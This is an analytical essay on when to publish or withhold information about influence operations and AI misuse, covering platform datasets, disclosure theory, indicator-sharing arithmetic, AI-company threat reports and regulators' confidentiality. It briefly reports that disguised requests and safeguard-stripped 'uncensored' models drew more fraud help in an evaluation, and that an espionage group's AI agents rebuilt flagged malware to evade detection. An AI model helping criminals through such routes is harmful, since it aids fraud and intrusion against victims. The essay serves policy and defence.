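Social media companies have tried several degrees of openness about influence operations. In October 2018 Twitter released more than ten million tweets from accounts that it linked to Russian and Iranian operations, and it kept adding datasets until late 2021. This let outsiders study the operations' effects. Eady and colleagues (2023), writing in *Nature Communications*, matched the Russian accounts to the feeds of Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.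 They could not have checked this from a company's own summary, and their findings made the operation look less powerful than many people had assumed.

Publication has done less to stop the operators. Meta exposed Doppelgänger in September 2022 and later published lists of its web addresses, but the Social Design Agency kept registering new ones. Operation Overload also continued after CheckFirst's reports. Neither case shows what the operators would have done without the publicity. Exposure may have slowed them a little, or it may have helped them, since some adversaries benefit from it.

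In 2022 Twitter began to give its data to approved researchers instead of everybody. A good reason to restrict access is that a dataset of removed accounts may include hijacked accounts and people the company linked to an operation by mistake. The risk of teaching the operators a lot is a weaker reason, because they already know which of their accounts have disappeared. They don't know how Twitter connected the accounts, but the company can release the posts without revealing that.

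Vetted access depends on the company continuing to offer it. Twitter's programme stalled after Elon Musk bought the company, which in 2023 also ended free access to its data for researchers in general. In a survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, pausing or changing more than 100 projects about the platform, by then called X. Any drop since then in outsiders' reports of operations on X is therefore poor evidence that there were fewer operations. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following popular public posts, in August 2024. EU rules that took effect in late 2025 let vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, so access depends less on a company's goodwill, at least in Europe.

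### When disclosure helps security

The law professor Peter Swire set out the best-known theory of disclosure in 2004, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He started from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships". To decide between them, Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing the position of a hidden gun helps the enemy a great deal and one's own side hardly at all. Publishing the code of a widely used program tells attackers little that they couldn't find out by experiment, and many people may help to fix it.

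Some secret defences also stay effective longer than others. A pit covered with leaves catches the first attacker, but survivors warn the others. A secret defence therefore lasts longest when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each failure, they don't talk to each other, and the defender can change the defence between attacks. Scam filters are hard to keep secret because scammers send thousands of messages, see which ones arrive, and compare notes on forums. A signal used only for measurement is much easier to keep secret because it never triggers a ban that attackers could learn from.

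Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the openness of software security. Disclosing a software flaw usually favours defenders because a patch exists or soon will, and it reaches most users automatically. Many harms from AI can't be patched. If a paper explains how to imitate a voice convincingly, no software update will make people harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking whether the adversary would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether adversaries and defenders are able to use it, and how easily a solution could spread. They argue that the decision has to be made case by case, and don't conclude that secrecy is usually right.

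One reply is that the answer to their first question is often yes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper on open-weight models that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what search engines and existing tools already allow. A second reply is that people can adapt, although more slowly than software. The fact-checkers who learned to ignore Operation Overload's emails did so partly by sharing what they had seen.

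Most of this debate is about research that gives people new abilities, but adversaries who read a threat report mainly learn how they were caught. Swire's theory fits threat reports better. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry applies to the parts that describe a new method of attack in enough detail to copy.

### An indicator that catches 500 cases a month

The arithmetic of a single decision shows which facts matter. A company has a secret indicator that catches 500 cases of misuse a month on its own service. If it publishes the indicator, three other platforms can use it too, and together the four catch 1,700 cases in the first month. But adversaries read it as well, so the number halves every month after that:

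1,700 + 850 + 425 + ... = 3,400

Keeping the secret catches more only if the secret lasts longer than about seven months, because at 500 a month it takes 3,400 ÷ 500 = 6.8 months to catch up.

The company could also share the indicator privately with the three other platforms. Together, the four would catch 1,700 a month until adversaries found out. In the table, a secret or shared indicator catches nothing once adversaries learn about it, though in practice it would become less effective gradually.

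| Adversaries learn about it after | Kept secret | Published at once | Shared privately with three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 3,400 | 1,700 |
| 2 months | 1,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 7 months | 3,500 | 3,400 | 11,900 |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 3,400 | 20,400 |

Private sharing is better than secrecy in every row, and it beats publication if the indicator stays private for more than two months. But each row assumes that a shared indicator lasts as long as one held by a single company. Four companies have more employees, contractors and inboxes than one, so a leak is more likely. If each company has a 5% chance a month of leaking the indicator, one company can keep it secret for 20 months on average and catch 10,000 cases. With four companies, the chance that at least one leaks it is 18.5% a month, so it lasts about 5.4 months on average and catches about 9,200 cases, fewer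 than if one company had kept it secret. Private sharing is therefore better than secrecy when the partners are more careful than that, or when adversaries are most likely to discover the indicator by experiment, which doesn't depend much on the number of employees.

Indicators also become less effective without being leaked, because adversaries change their tools for other reasons. If the secret indicator catches 10% fewer cases each month, it needs 11 months instead of seven to catch more cases in total than publication would. If it catches 15% fewer each month, it never does, because its total would level off at about 3,330 cases.

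The company could keep the indicator secret for six months and then publish it. If adversaries still don't know about it by then and it works as well as it does now, the total is 3,000 + 3,400 = 6,400 cases, more than from either publishing now or keeping it secret for a year. If adversaries work it out before then, the company loses most of the value of publishing. The case for a delay therefore depends on being able to notice when the indicator starts catching fewer cases.

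The number of cases caught can overstate the number prevented, for example when the company uses a secret indicator to ban 500 scammers who then open accounts on another platform. Publishing the indicator lets several platforms block them at once. But scammers who drop a published indicator may be hiding better rather than scamming less. The halving rate here is invented, but a company could estimate its own by releasing indicators in random batches.

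### The dispute over Anthropic's indicators

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the suspected state-sponsored campaign, which had targeted about thirty organisations, included no indicators of compromise, such as web addresses or file fingerprints. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers complained that this left defenders with nothing to search for and outsiders with nothing to check. The complaint was fair, because a company that wondered whether it had been targeted had to wait to hear from Anthropic or the authorities.

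A list of indicators might have been short and not very useful to defenders, because the attackers had relied heavily on ordinary open-source tools, whose traces would match those of many legitimate security testers. Anthropic also said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But even a short list lets another firm confirm that the attack happened, and many of the doubts in November 2025 were about whether it had.

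Anthropic's September 2026 report is more specific. For GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, it names the malware, an operator's handle and the software used to steal WhatsApp conversations, and the case study has a section for indicators of compromise. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, it gives aliases and the web address of a shop that imitated the French police and sold stolen payment cards.

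Organisations can search their old logs for indicators from GTG-20006, such as file fingerprints and addresses, to find past intrusions. The group's agents rebuilt any malware that a security product flagged, so the indicators are of little use for blocking future attacks. But rebuilding the malware doesn't change what a victim's server has already recorded. The indicators therefore remain useful however much the group adapts, as long as victims have kept their logs. This is a strong reason to publish them soon after a takedown instead of a year later.

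A criminal who sells stolen cards under an alias needs customers to recognise it, so dropping it costs money. Publishing an alias therefore does less damage to later measurement than publishing a telltale phrase that anybody can delete.

The decision also depends on what others have already published. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. Anthropic therefore gave away little by describing the method again, and added that AI had been behind it.

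### Publishing a test without the questions

Evaluations of what AI models will do for criminals raise the same problem. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests of 14 models with prompts about romance scams, impersonated chief executives and identity theft. The team published the method, scores and general design but withheld the prompts, detailed marking instructions and code, which verified researchers can request.

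The models gave little help overall, with 88.5% of answers scoring in the bottom two of six grades for usable material. But 22.5% of answers from "uncensored" models, which have been retrained to remove their safeguards, reached grade four or higher. Models also gave more help when the researchers disguised the purpose of a request.

A fraudster would arguably learn more from those published findings than from the withheld prompts, because the findings indicate which kind of model to use and how to ask. But there is a good defence for publishing them if we ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what adversaries already have. Sellers advertise uncensored models openly, and disguising a request is the first thing most people would try. Regulators and AI companies, by contrast, need to know that safeguards make a large difference.

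Withholding the prompts also prevents AI companies from training their models on the test, but it makes the results harder to check. An AI model did the marking, and on usable material it agreed with human experts less than they agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). An outsider who suspects that the marking was too lenient has to apply for the instructions first. Publishing a few retired prompts with their marks would help, as would a fingerprint of the full set.

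AI companies are often badly set up to receive private disclosures. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a security problem. Where channels exist, jailbreaks are usually outside their scope. A researcher who finds a way to make a model write malware may therefore have to choose between publishing it and telling nobody. The 90-day disclosure period also depends on the vendor being able to make a lasting fix, which is doubtful for a model that responds to endless variations of a request.

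### What regulators keep to themselves

Reporting confidentially to a government looks like an easy way to avoid the dilemma. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive from companies, including trade secrets. California's law on leading AI developers exempts their incident reports from public-records requests. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with anonymised and combined figures.

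Ordinary software has a stricter reporting timetable. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are using, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). These reports go to government cybersecurity teams, not to the public.

Anonymised totals protect companies and victims, but they can still inform an adversary. If a group carries out one serious attack in a year and then reads that the authorities received no reports of that kind, it learns that nobody noticed. A total of one in a narrow category is nearly as informative. Regulators can avoid this by using broad categories, giving ranges such as "fewer than ten", and covering a whole year. When there are very few incidents, a range may be all they can safely publish.

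When incident reports are confidential, nobody outside the government can check whether the regulator classifies incidents consistently or whether companies report everything they should. An auditor with access to the reports could publish an opinion on both without revealing any individual case. Publishing the number of companies that filed any report would also have some value. If most of the developers covered by a law never file one, readers should suspect underreporting before concluding that AI has become safe.

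### Options by content, audience and delay

One investigation produces several kinds of information that become outdated at different rates, so the choice is seldom between publishing a report and withholding it. The table gives a reasonable default for each kind.

| Content | Audience | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints and web addresses found on victims' systems | Everybody | Days after the takedown, so that victims can search their logs |
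| Addresses of servers that police are about to seize | Police and hosting companies | Until the seizure |
| An indicator that several platforms could use | A few careful partners, then everybody | A fixed period, or sooner if the catch starts to fall |
| Signals inside the company's own detectors | An outside auditor | Until the company retires them |
| Totals, with the unit, the period, the number of cases to choose from and a range | Everybody | A fixed schedule |
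| Posts from removed accounts | Everybody, or vetted researchers if real people could be identified | A few months, to remove mistakes |
| Prompts from a misuse evaluation | Verified researchers, with a few examples for everybody | Until the test is out of date |
| A new method of misuse that other companies could block | Those companies | A deadline, such as 90 days |
| A new method that nobody can block | Governments and the people most at risk, in general terms | Until there is a defence, or until criminals use it widely |

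The last row is the hardest to apply, because the company often believes that "nobody can block it" without knowing whether that is true. One way to find out is to tell a few competent outsiders.

For the rows with a deadline, the company should announce the rule in advance but not the date in each case. If adversaries know that a method will become public on 1 March, they have a reason to use it as much as possible in February, as the people who attacked RSA may have done. The totals, however, should come out on dates that everybody knows. If a company publishes figures only when it has good news, readers will learn to worry when it publishes nothing, and a competent adversary may learn something from that too.

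Someone also has to decide who counts as a careful partner or a vetted researcher. A short list keeps leaks rare, but it tends to include the large companies and famous universities that already have the most data. Small platforms gain the most from a shared indicator because they have the fewest investigators, and adversaries displaced from large platforms may well move to them. A sensible test for a partner is whether it can act on the information and keep it private, which it can first show with a less valuable indicator.
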